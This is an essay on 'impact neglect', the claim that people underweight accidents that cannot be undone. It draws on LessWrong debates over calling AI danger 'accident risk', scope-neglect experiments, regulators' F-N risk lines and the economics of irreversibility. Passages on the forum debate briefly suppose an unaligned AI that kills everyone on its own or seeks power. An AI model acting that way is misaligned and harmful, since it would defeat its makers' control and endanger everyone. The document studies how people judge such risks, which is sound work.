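# Impact neglect: how people judge accidents that could not be undone

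## The claim that people misjudge irreversible accidents

Impact neglect is the supposed error of accepting that an accident could happen but giving too little weight to how large and how permanent its consequences could be. A typical case would be someone who hears that a technology might destroy civilisation by accident and worries about it roughly as much as about a factory fire or a crane collapse. Whether people really do this is an open question.

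"Impact neglect" is not a standard term in psychology. The closest published term is probably "consequence neglect", which Berger, Brown and colleagues used in *The Five Neglects* (2010) for ignoring the magnitude of an outcome. They list it alongside probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and disregard how unlikely it is. Consequence neglect should leave a society underprepared for rare catastrophes, while probability neglect should make it overspend on them. These two tendencies can hardly both be the norm, and people's dread of some technologies is a reason to doubt that they generally underrate catastrophes.

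An ordinary industrial accident is an unintended event in a workplace or plant that does limited damage and leaves the industry able to learn and continue. An irreversible accident is an unintended event whose main losses nobody can repair, replace or recover from. Whether an accident is irreversible depends on whose losses one counts. A fatal fall from a roof is irreversible for the roofer, but other builders can investigate it and put up a rail. If an accident killed everyone, no one would be left to investigate it or learn from it. Builders may also learn from a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard.

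The usual way to compare a rare event with a common one is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Berger and colleagues take an example from the jurist Richard Posner, who puts the yearly chance of a collision with a large asteroid, of the sort that may have killed the dinosaurs, between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. If such a collision killed eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 to 160 deaths a year. Berger and colleagues suggest that governments spend so little on asteroids because people see the tiny probability and don't consider the consequences. They may be right, but 80 to 160 deaths a year is not an enormous figure for a whole planet, and it doesn't reflect the fact that nobody would be born afterwards. Anyone who wants to count that permanence has to add it to the damage figure.

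### The dispute over the word "accident"

The claim is easiest to see in a dispute over vocabulary on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In *Proposal*, Christopher King (2023) urged people who fear unaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers never intended) to call the danger an accident risk, "in the same sense of the word as industrial accident". He wanted to distinguish it from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. He wanted the new term to be used alongside the older term "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, not replace it.

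King argues through two imaginary conversations. In one, Alice hears that Bob worries about existential risk from AI and assumes he means misuse. Bob says he means an AI that kills everyone on its own. She asks whether anything else is like that. He suggests nuclear explosions, which sound to her like misuse again. He then mentions the old worry that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, which she has never heard of. Finally, he brings up "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. Alice is left with nothing to compare the risk to and about a 10% chance of looking into it.

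In the other conversation, Bob starts by saying "accident risk". Alice immediately thinks of a car crash or an industrial accident, and asks whether more laboratory testing would help. Bob answers that even testing is risky, because the "impact radius" would extend far beyond the laboratory. She then thinks of nuclear weapons tests and biohazards, and he tells her that the radius may be even bigger. There is now about a 30% chance that she will look into it further.

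King invented both percentages, but the dialogue illustrates where impact neglect could arise. Alice first guesses a car crash, so she has assumed a scale along with the category, and Bob needs two more remarks to correct her. If she had left after her first reply, she would have understood the cause but not the scale. King has her stay, but nobody knows how many real listeners would.

King also likes the comparison because, he says, society handles heavy machinery better than it handles AI. A machine's maker can't rely on good intentions or one expert's brilliant safety plan, and has to bring in risk management as well. This counts against the idea that thinking of industrial accidents must make people complacent. But King mixes two kinds of industrial safety. Workers losing limbs are a matter of occupational safety, which tries to prevent injuries to individual workers, such as falls and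 cuts. The "impact radius" belongs to process safety, which tries to prevent fires, explosions and releases that could destroy a plant or harm many people. A listener who hears "industrial accident" and thinks of an exploding refinery is much closer to imagining an irreversible AI accident than one who thinks of a severed finger.

Readers of the post raised other doubts. One thought the situation was closer to war, because the frightening thing is an opponent with its own purposes. Another, broadly in favour, noted that "accident" implies a deviation from a safe normal course, whereas some researchers expect disaster to be the normal course. A third used health and safety officers' distinction between a hazard, which is something that can do harm, and risk, which is the likelihood that it will, so a severe hazard can carry a minute risk. In those terms, impact neglect would be a failure to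 consider the hazard properly.

Lee Sharkey had earlier argued for the phrase "AI accidents", which he applied to accidents of any size. His examples ranged from a self-driving car crash, through a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, to the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical machine that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. He liked having a single scale because sceptics and worriers could agree about the lower end and argue only about how far up to go. Critics replied that the phrase does not convey how large the disaster could be. Any broad definition of an AI accident has the same problem, even a good one such as harm from an AI system, at any scale, that neither its developers nor its users intended.

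The machine-learning researcher David Krueger criticized the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). He argues that it makes the harm sound unpredictable, when he expects the harm to come from reckless and negligent deployment of systems whose dangers were painfully obvious. He also objects to "misuse", because hardly anyone sets out to destroy the world. He thinks most of the danger is "structural", like climate change, because competition and bad incentives push developers to cut corners. He later added that he objects mainly to the pairing of the two words, which leaves out structural causes.

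In the comments under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger objected that the word "accident" "sounds minor", which bears directly on impact neglect. People use the word for breaking a plate, which is far less serious than destroying a universe. He did not think the word excuses developers. Evan Murphy proposed "catastrophic accident risk" as a fix, though he doubted that sounding minor was the term's main problem.

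Several other commenters disagreed with Krueger and defended the word as engineers use it. John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes cited the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, whose report on the nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald added that in aviation, "accident" means something like an unplanned and undesired loss and doesn't imply that nobody saw it coming. But Olivier Coutu replied that the road safety field is dropping the word because it sounds like an excuse.

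These examples seriously weaken Krueger's point about connotation, but not Bensinger's. Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes did limited damage, and nuclear power and aviation carried on afterward, so such cases might teach people to expect any accident to be survivable. No one in the discussion had data. Byrnes cited how some radio hosts had talked that morning, and Coutu cited a magazine article. The discussion shows that well-informed people hear the word differently, but it provides very little evidence of how the word affects a stranger's estimate of the stakes.

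### Three claims that can fail separately

"People misjudge irreversible accidents" is too vague to test because it combines at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One form of the claim is that people's concern grows much more slowly than the harm does. Psychologists call the extreme form scope neglect, which means valuing a problem nearly the same when it is many times larger. For example, people offer about the same sum to save a few thousand birds as to save a couple of hundred thousand. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applies this to catastrophes, writing that a prospective toll that rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million does not make anyone ten times as determined to prevent it. An experimenter could test the claim on accidents by holding the probability fixed, varying the toll, and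 measuring how much people's responses change.

Another claim is that people overlook permanence. Size and permanence tend to occur together and are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 25 to 50 million and that of the Second World War at 60 million. Both are among the largest disasters on record, and humanity recovered from both. An accident that killed as many people and also ruled out recovery would be worse, but a person could be quite sensitive to the number of deaths and still miss that difference. An experiment to test this claim has to keep the death toll constant and vary only whether anyone can rebuild.

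The remaining claim is that people classify an event by its cause or type and judge its seriousness by that category, as in the example of Alice's car crash. One can test this by describing the same outcome as an accident, an attack or a disaster and seeing whether people's wish to prevent it changes. A person may reasonably think an accident is less wicked than a murder, so only a change in how much prevention they think the outcome deserves would support the claim.

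Yudkowsky makes an anecdotal observation that bears on classing by type. People evaluate descriptions of events instead of the events themselves, he says, and they put "human extinction" in a "separate magisterium" with myth, philosophy books and films. People who would be horrified at a plan to destroy Paris will calmly discuss the end of the species, which would include everyone in Paris. If he is right, some people fail to worry because they treat the danger as fiction, and calling it an "industrial accident" could make them take it more seriously, because they know such accidents happen. King was hoping for something like that. The same label might then raise one listener's concern and lower another's, and an average over both would show no effect.

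### When calm is not neglect

A person can dismiss a possible catastrophe without making any of these errors. The most common reason must be that they think it very unlikely. Yudkowsky recalls that when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", because he considered the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Fermi was wrong about the probability, but nothing in the story suggests that he failed to understand what such a weapon would do.

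Distrust works in a similar way. A listener who suspects that the person giving the warning is exaggerating or has something to sell will discount any number that comes with it. Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, report experimental evidence that how much people rely on statistics about how often something happens depends on how much they trust the data. Whether or not the discounting is wise, it concerns the evidence, and the listener may still have a clear view of the stakes.

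People can also disagree about irreversible accidents because their values differ. In the comments under his post, Krueger says he is not very worried that humanity will hold back from advanced AI forever and so waste its "cosmic endowment", the resources of the universe that its descendants might use. He thinks that outcome unlikely, and he is not sure that humans would use the endowment well. Yudkowsky counts those distant galaxies among the stakes. Both men have considered the scale of the future, but they value it differently. Someone who cares only about people now alive will regard extinction as some eight billion deaths and nothing more. That ethical position is open to argument, but an experiment on bias cannot refute it.

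Another explanation, from Krueger, is that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. Berger and colleagues call the general pattern "external risk neglect". Towns near St. Louis, for example, build levees that protect their own streets but push floodwater onto their neighbours, who then build levees of their own. Berger and colleagues consider this rational for the town that builds. Similarly, a developer who would collect the profit while the rest of the world bore nearly all of the possible loss may fully understand the size of that loss and still go ahead.

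People also judge whether there is danger by how others react. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came under the door of a room where subjects were sitting. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting subjects sat together, someone reported it 38% of the time. A subject sitting with two confederates who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. The subjects who had company presumably still knew what fire does, but they judged from the calm faces around them whether there was one.

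The fact that a public, a company or a government does little about a possible catastrophe does not by itself establish impact neglect. A fair test needs people who accept the stated probability, trust its source and have said what they value, and it must then vary only the accident's size, permanence or label. Yudkowsky warns, alongside his own list of biases, that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first refute the opponent's factual errors, and that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. Someone who accuses a sceptic of impact neglect must therefore still argue that the accident could happen.

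### Biases borrowed from other subjects

The claim is plausible only because of a large body of experiments on other subjects. Yudkowsky's chapter goes through more than a dozen known biases and considers how each would affect judgements about global catastrophe. Apart from scope neglect, the most relevant passage concerns floods. Research from 1962 found that people living on flood plains seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently experienced. Later work found that dams and levees made floods rarer but led people to relax their precautions, and that the damage per flood rose so much that the average yearly damage increased. Yudkowsky infers that people who have experienced only small hazards treat them as an upper limit, and that they will tend to underestimate extinction because humanity has never encountered it.

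A flood-plain resident might respond sensibly to a flood ten times larger if someone described it to him, but the possibility never crosses his mind. This is a different mechanism from compressing size. The problem is worst where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It looks steadily profitable for long stretches but loses $10.20 on average each time.

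Yudkowsky acknowledged that all of this was extrapolation. He wrote in 2008 that he knew of no published experiments specifically on the psychology of existential risk, and that there should be some.

Roy-Stang and Davies, cognitive scientists at Carleton University, extend his list to advanced AI. They gathered biases from earlier catalogues, picked those that seemed relevant, and dropped the ones for which they found less convincing evidence or no clear example. This method can identify possible errors but can't measure how common they are among AI developers or officials, and Roy-Stang and Davies don't claim that it does. The bias in their review closest to impact neglect is perhaps normalcy bias, the expectation that events will unfold as usual even when there are signs that they won't. They also note that many of the biases can lead people to either overestimate or underestimate danger.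 For example, a film about killer robots may make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and a company's repeated assurances may make it seem safer.

Some of the findings they cite do not fit easily with a simple account of neglect. In one laboratory experiment, people learned about rare, very large losses in line with a standard model of probability, provided the experimenters kept out confusing information and incentives. Other research suggests that scope neglect is stronger in decisions that feel close in time and personal distance. If that carries over to AI, people might judge a remote catastrophe more proportionately than one that seems imminent, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

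Roy-Stang and Davies propose many experiments to test whether the biases apply to AI as they predict. For scope neglect, they would ask people to imagine a present decision as if it were far in the past or future, and see whether their answers depend more on the numbers. They would also try paying people for good reasoning. For the bystander effect, they would survey people who see more than a 5% chance of catastrophe this century and check whether those who think others are doing nothing are the least likely to act themselves. They would also show people headlines putting the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and measure the change in attitude. The headline experiment varies the probability but not the outcome, so it could detect probability neglect but not impact neglect. None of the designs keeps the death toll constant while changing whether humanity could recover,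 which is the comparison needed to test the claim about permanence.

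## How much more an irreversible accident should weigh

Judging that a person gives an accident too little weight requires some idea of the right weight. Expected loss gives a minimum. An accident that kills ten people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. So does an accident that kills a thousand people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should work equally hard to prevent either, and would not be neglecting the larger accident by worrying about both equally.

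The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting the innocent would be worse. In both places, people decide how much proof to ask for based on how bad the worse mistake would be. Price concludes that anyone who dismisses a warning about extinction carries a much heavier burden of proof than the person giving it.

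He doesn't give a formula, but we can derive one from expected loss. If people are willing to ignore any risk with an expected loss below some small number of deaths L, then they can ignore an accident that would kill D people only if its probability is below L/D. If the accident would kill a thousand times as many people, that threshold is a thousand times lower.

Price also uses aviation to suggest a number for AI. He counts about 100,000 commercial flights a day and assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk that people might accept from an AI that threatened the whole species. The bound is very generous, because an airliner carries a few hundred people, whereas eight billion would be at stake here. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing them all would mean 800 expected deaths each time anyone took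 it. It is also unclear whether the equivalent of a flight would be training a new system, releasing it or using it for a year. If the world ran risky AI trials as often as it flies aeroplanes, this rate would produce a fatal one about every hundred days. Aviation can continue at that rate because investigators learn from each crash.

Price wrote his essay in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks. He thinks the most charitable explanation is that the editors had missed his rule altogether, which would be close to impact neglect. But the editorial contrasted these fears with "actual risks", which sounds more like a judgement that the danger isn't real. An editor who puts the probability at practically zero has nothing to multiply by the impact. Price's better complaint is that *Nature*'s editors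 could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

The rule sets a threshold for when a risk deserves attention. Investigating a risk is far less expensive than halting an industry, so the same small probability might justify an inquiry but not a ban.

### The lines that regulators draw

Safety regulators have had to decide how rare a large accident should be. Many of them use an F-N curve, a graph in which N is a number of deaths and F is how often per year one expects an accident that kills at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph and checks whether the curve for a chemical plant, say, stays below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in the Dutch university's online textbook, gives the general form of such a line:

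F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk-neutral. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which is risk-averse. The usual reason for the steeper line is that the public minds a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand deaths in separate car crashes.

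Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published only one point on such a graph. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Reports on their dangers went before Parliament, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors judging whether a major hazard site had made its risks "as low as reasonably practicable". It assumed a line through that point with an α of 1, which implies a C of 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

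The Dutch line was much steeper. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree published in the Staatsblad, the official gazette, listed frequencies of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with at least 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. Each frequency equals 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths. These were not strict limits, but an authority that granted a permit had to state how the site compared with them. According to TU Delft, the authority had to give reasons for accepting a risk whether it was above or below the line.

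Extending both lines to the present population of the world, about eight billion, gives the following.

| Deaths, at least | British line (0.01 / N), per year | Dutch line (0.001 / N²), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10^12 | about 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

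Only the British figure for 50 deaths and the Dutch figures for 10, 100 and 1,000 are official; the others are calculated. At 50 deaths the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one, and at eight billion it is about 80 billion times stricter. Nearly all of that gap comes from α, which people chose with chemical plants in mind.

### Why the extended lines cannot guide anyone

HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Human extinction is much less like an accident at a chemical works than a stadium crush is. The criterion also covers one site at a time and sets no limit on the number of sites.

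Nobody could show that a project met either figure. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10^12 would happen about once in 70 times the universe's present age. Any calculation with such a result is much more likely to contain a mistake than the accident is to happen. Even the lower end of Posner's range for the chance of a large asteroid collision is 8,000 times the extended British figure. HSE likes F-N curves partly because they allow a comparison between industrial accidents and the natural disasters that society has to live with. On that comparison, a limit of 1 in 10^12 would be odd, because a project that met it would add almost nothing to a danger that people already face.

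It is also unclear whether large accidents deserve any weight beyond their expected deaths. The HSE guidance mentions research that questioned giving them extra weight, and the guidance told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. The TU Delft textbook describes a Dutch proposal for whole countries that does give them extra weight. It takes the expected number of deaths a year and adds three times the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number may vary. For example, one system might have a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people. Each causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second (the textbook prints 0.0099 for the first, which is the variance), so the totals are about 0.3 and 3. The proposal therefore treats the second system as about ten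 times worse. Applied to Posner's asteroid, using his lower probability, the same formula turns 80 expected deaths a year into a score of about 2.4 million. Someone who thinks 80 is the right figure will disagree with someone who prefers 2.4 million about almost everything to do with asteroids, even though both have taken the size of the collision into account.

The Netherlands itself has moved away from the line. The law that replaced the decree on 1 January 2024 has no standard value for group risk, according to *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* by the law firm Stibbe. Municipalities must take group risk into account within "focus areas" around hazardous sites, where people indoors may not have enough protection from a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud. The explosion area around one kind of gas tank extends 160 metres. A 2026 draft decree, Ministerie van Infrastructuur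 en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, still describes the weighing of group risk as an important pillar of the policy. The new approach is closer to what the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* calls deterministic assessment, which considers how far an accident's effects would reach but not how probable the accident is. Britain has changed less. HSE (2025) has archived its 2001 document but is republishing the framework and does not intend to change the principles.

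Regulators also use a measure that ignores the size of an accident: individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person will die. HSE regards 1 in a million as very low and uses it as a guideline for what is broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that two events can carry the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than a hundred. An accident with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone would meet the guideline for every person on Earth, but it would cause an expected 8,000 deaths a year. If an official applied only this test to a global technology, it would be fair to call the result impact neglect, whatever the official intended. HSE avoids the mistake by considering the risk of multiple deaths separately, though Stanley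 and colleagues, who are safety consultants, find that companies often confuse the two kinds of risk.

The lines are still useful for judging people's attitudes. If a person's tolerance for an accident falls less than proportionally as deaths rise, they are giving size less weight than either country's line does. If it falls in proportion or faster, their attitude has official precedent and would be hard to call a bias.

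A more practical approach is to put a price on reducing the risk. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued the prevention of one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and it mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the benefit where the risk is high. At that price, eliminating the asteroid danger would be worth about £130 million a year by Posner's lower estimate, or £1.3 billion with the factor of ten. This approach also fails for larger probabilities. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths, and preventing them at the same price would cost more than the world produces in a year.

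### What permanence adds

All of these figures count deaths, and none depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. HSE concedes there is no generally agreed weight for "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way".

Two papers from 1974 deal with part of this problem. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that someone could permanently develop now or preserve for the time being. If it were developed, people might later learn that they would rather have kept it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this possibility should count against development even for someone with no aversion to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose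 the irreversible option too often, because he overlooks the value of being able to act on what he learns.

Suppose a project yields 10 a year for two years and has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do 150 of harm in the second year. By the end of the first year everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

If the operators can stop the project in time, starting now yields 10 in the first year. In the second year, there is a 90% chance that the project is safe and yields another 10; otherwise they shut it down and get nothing. The expected total is 10 + 9 = 19. Waiting a year yields nothing in the first year and the same expected 9 in the second, so they should start now.

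If nobody can stop the project once it is running, starting now yields 20 over the two years minus 10% of 150, which comes to 5. Waiting is still worth 9, because the operators will never start a project they know to be dangerous, so in this case they should wait.

Under an ordinary calculation of expected loss, the unstoppable project is better than doing nothing, since 5 is more than 0. That calculation is correct for those two options, but it leaves out the option of deciding next year. The ability to stop is worth 14, the difference between 19 and 5, although neither the size of the harm nor its probability changed.

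Starting the unstoppable project is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is below 13.3%, because the benefit of 20 then exceeds the expected harm. It is better than waiting only if the chance is below 1 in 14, or about 7.1%. So the irreversibility of the decision roughly halves the risk that the operators should accept. The effect is larger if the benefits last longer. If the project would yield 10 a year for fifty years, and the possible harm is much greater than all of those benefits, the option to wait a year and find out whether the project is dangerous lowers the acceptable risk about fiftyfold. This is because waiting gives up only one year of benefits, while doing nothing gives up all fifty.

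The example concerns a decision that nobody can reverse, which differs slightly from a loss that nobody can repair. People might be able to clean up the damage from an unstoppable project, while a project that anyone could switch off might kill someone before they did. An accident that ended humanity would involve both an irreversible decision and an irreparable loss. Ethics has to settle how much the permanence of the loss should add to the 150 of harm. Derek Parfit sharpened this question by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone.

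### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. In the example, the year of waiting settles the question completely. Suppose instead that a year of research never raised a false alarm but detected only some dangerous projects. Waiting would then be better than starting at once only if the research detected more than about 71% of them, because a weaker test would let too many through in the second year.

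If waiting teaches nothing, the operators face the same 10% chance a year later, with only one year of benefits left. Starting then would be worth 10 minus 15, or −5, so they would never start. Waiting is therefore worth 0, compared with 5 for starting now. Someone who believes that the dangers can be discovered only through operation can therefore reasonably favour going ahead with something irreversible, as long as its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. If they don't, he should not start, and further delay is pointless.

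A third option may be a trial that people can stop. If the operators ran the project at a tenth of its size for the first year, and this was harmless and revealed whether the full version was dangerous, they would get 1 in the first year and an expected 9 in the second, for a total of 10, which is better than starting at full size or waiting. This only works if the trial can be stopped and is too small to do serious harm. If even testing is dangerous, as Bob says of AI in King's dialogue, the trial has the same defect as the project. If the dangers appear only at full size, the trial will be safe, but the operators will learn nothing about them from it.

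Much of the disagreement over whether to delay a dangerous technology is about whether people can learn a lot by studying it beforehand or will learn mainly by using it. People can disagree about this even if they agree entirely on how bad and how permanent the worst accident would be.

### Tiny chances and costly caution

A rule that lets tiny probabilities matter is open to abuse. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", a stranger with no weapon demands someone's wallet and promises a vast benefit in return, or threatens a vast harm. The victim hardly believes him, but if the victim goes by expected value, the stranger can keep naming a larger benefit or harm until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

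Price admits this is a reasonable point. He replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the objection hardly matters for AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. If those claims are credible, this is a fair answer for AI, but it does less to defend the rule, because nobody needs a special principle to take a 5% chance of extinction seriously. The rule makes a difference when the chance is more like 1 in 10 million, the figure Price himself uses for aviation, and his reply about AI doesn't apply to chances that small.

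His appeal to expertise is more useful. The mugger succeeds only if his credibility falls more slowly than his claims grow. If a threat to a million times as many people is more than a million times harder to believe, raising the number makes the expected loss smaller. An engineer who explains how a reactor could fail gives a reason to believe in the accident whatever the death toll, and the mugger gives none. An accident also can't kill more than the about eight billion people now alive, so someone who counts only their deaths can never face an unlimited threat. The problem is harder for those who count all the people who might live in the future, because that number has no obvious limit.

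The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different difficulty in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepts that it can be worth paying to keep options open, but points out that precautions can have irreversible costs too. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions may go into equipment that can't be turned back into money, while the gases themselves stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. A principle that forbids irreversible steps would forbid both the spending and the emissions. HSE gives the more everyday example of electricity, which kills a number of people every year but saves many more, for example by powering life-support machines. Those people would have died if a country had waited until electricity was perfectly safe.

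The worked example can include such losses. Suppose the project is a medicine, and a year's delay loses an additional 5 because some patients will die before it arrives. Waiting is then worth 4 instead of 9, so starting the unstoppable project, which is worth 5, is slightly better. Starting is better whenever this additional loss exceeds 4. If waiting would close off the opportunity altogether, it is worth nothing. Sunstein's objection refutes the view that irreversibility should always decide the matter, but not Arrow and Fisher's argument, which was always about weighing the value of keeping an option open against what is lost by waiting.

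Sunstein also observes that, strictly speaking, almost everything is irreversible, including a wasted evening and a death in traffic. If every choice counts as irreversible, the term is no help in identifying the ones that deserve special care. But the economic argument gives extra weight only to choices that remove options people might want later, and only where they can expect to learn something that would make them want those options. Hardly anyone would pay much to have a wasted evening back. The extinction of a beetle species when a valley is flooded for a reservoir is a harder case. Its importance depends on whether other species can fill the same role and on what biologists might still have learned from it. Human extinction is the extreme case because it would remove every later choice.

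## Experiments on the size of a loss

The best-known experiment on whether concern grows with the number harmed began after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected a dispute over the dollar value of the damage to people who would never visit the area, so it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something they can't buy in a market.

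For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues used questionnaires to ask shoppers at two malls what their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire-net covers to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper saw one of three versions, in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in every group. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test of whether offers rise with the number of birds saved.

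In 1999, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues suggested that the story calls up a single image, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in black oil, and that people put a price on their feelings about that image. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number has little effect on the price.

The averages are imprecise because individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the true gap between the average offers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds could be as large as about $37. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the average for 200,000 would have been $8,000. Few households could pay that, but tight budgets hardly explain why people did not offer a few dollars more for 20,000 birds than for 2,000.

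Economists who defend contingent valuation have criticized the questionnaire. Besides giving the number of birds, it described them as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the waterfowl population, so a shopper who went by the percentages would have seen three small amounts. Desvousges and colleagues also discarded 29% of the answers, mostly from people who named no figure or offered nothing as a protest. They report that other ways of cleaning the data made no real difference.

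Even if the result is right, it doesn't show which answer is wrong. $88 may be too little for 200,000 birds, or $80 may be far too much for 2,000. Likewise, someone who worries equally about a factory fire and the end of civilisation may be taking the fire too seriously.

### A curve for death tolls

In other experiments concern does grow with the number of deaths, but more and more slowly. A simple formula for this is:

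value = N^a

N is the number of deaths. If a is 1, twice as many deaths count twice as much. If a is below 1, each further death adds less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this "psychophysical numbing", because psychologists had already found similar curves for brightness and loudness. They cite an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars and a came out at 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (The paper prints three times, which would require an a of 0.5.)

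The formula gives very large accidents little weight relative to their death tolls. Eight billion deaths is 100 million times as many as 80 deaths. If a is 0.3, the larger toll weighs (10^8)^0.3 = 10^2.4, or about 250 times as much.

| a | Source of the value | Weight of a toll 100 million times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every death counts equally | 100 million |
| 0.5 | Some studies of brightness | 10,000 |
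| 0.32 | Death tolls of wars | about 360 |
| 0.3 | Round figure | about 250 |
| 0.02 | Fitted to the oil-pond offers | about 1.5 |

Someone with an a of 0.3 who multiplies these weights by probabilities will worry equally about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 80 people and a 1 in 250,000 yearly chance of one that kills everybody. The expected loss is 0.08 deaths a year in the first case and 32,000 in the second. This would be a clear example of impact neglect, and far more lenient towards large accidents than even the British regulators' line.

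But this extrapolates far beyond the tolls of past wars, and the steepness of the curve depends on how the question is worded. When the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, *a* increased to 0.99, which means the responses were almost proportional to the number of deaths. The low figure describes how people answered one kind of question and may not reflect a fixed attitude.

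### The same rescue in a large camp and a small one

If the curve flattens, saving a given number of lives will seem less valuable when more people are in danger. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 saves as many lives as cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000, but when a is 0.3, the first cut seems about 19 times as valuable. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this idea using the case of refugees who had fled Rwanda in 1994 for camps in Zaire, where many had cholera.

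In their first study, 54 students imagined being an official in a small developing country and compared aid programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students never saw these two together, but compared each with a plan to repair roads and a plan to create jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When the experimenters then asked directly where it was better to save the lives, 44% said the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% said the large one.

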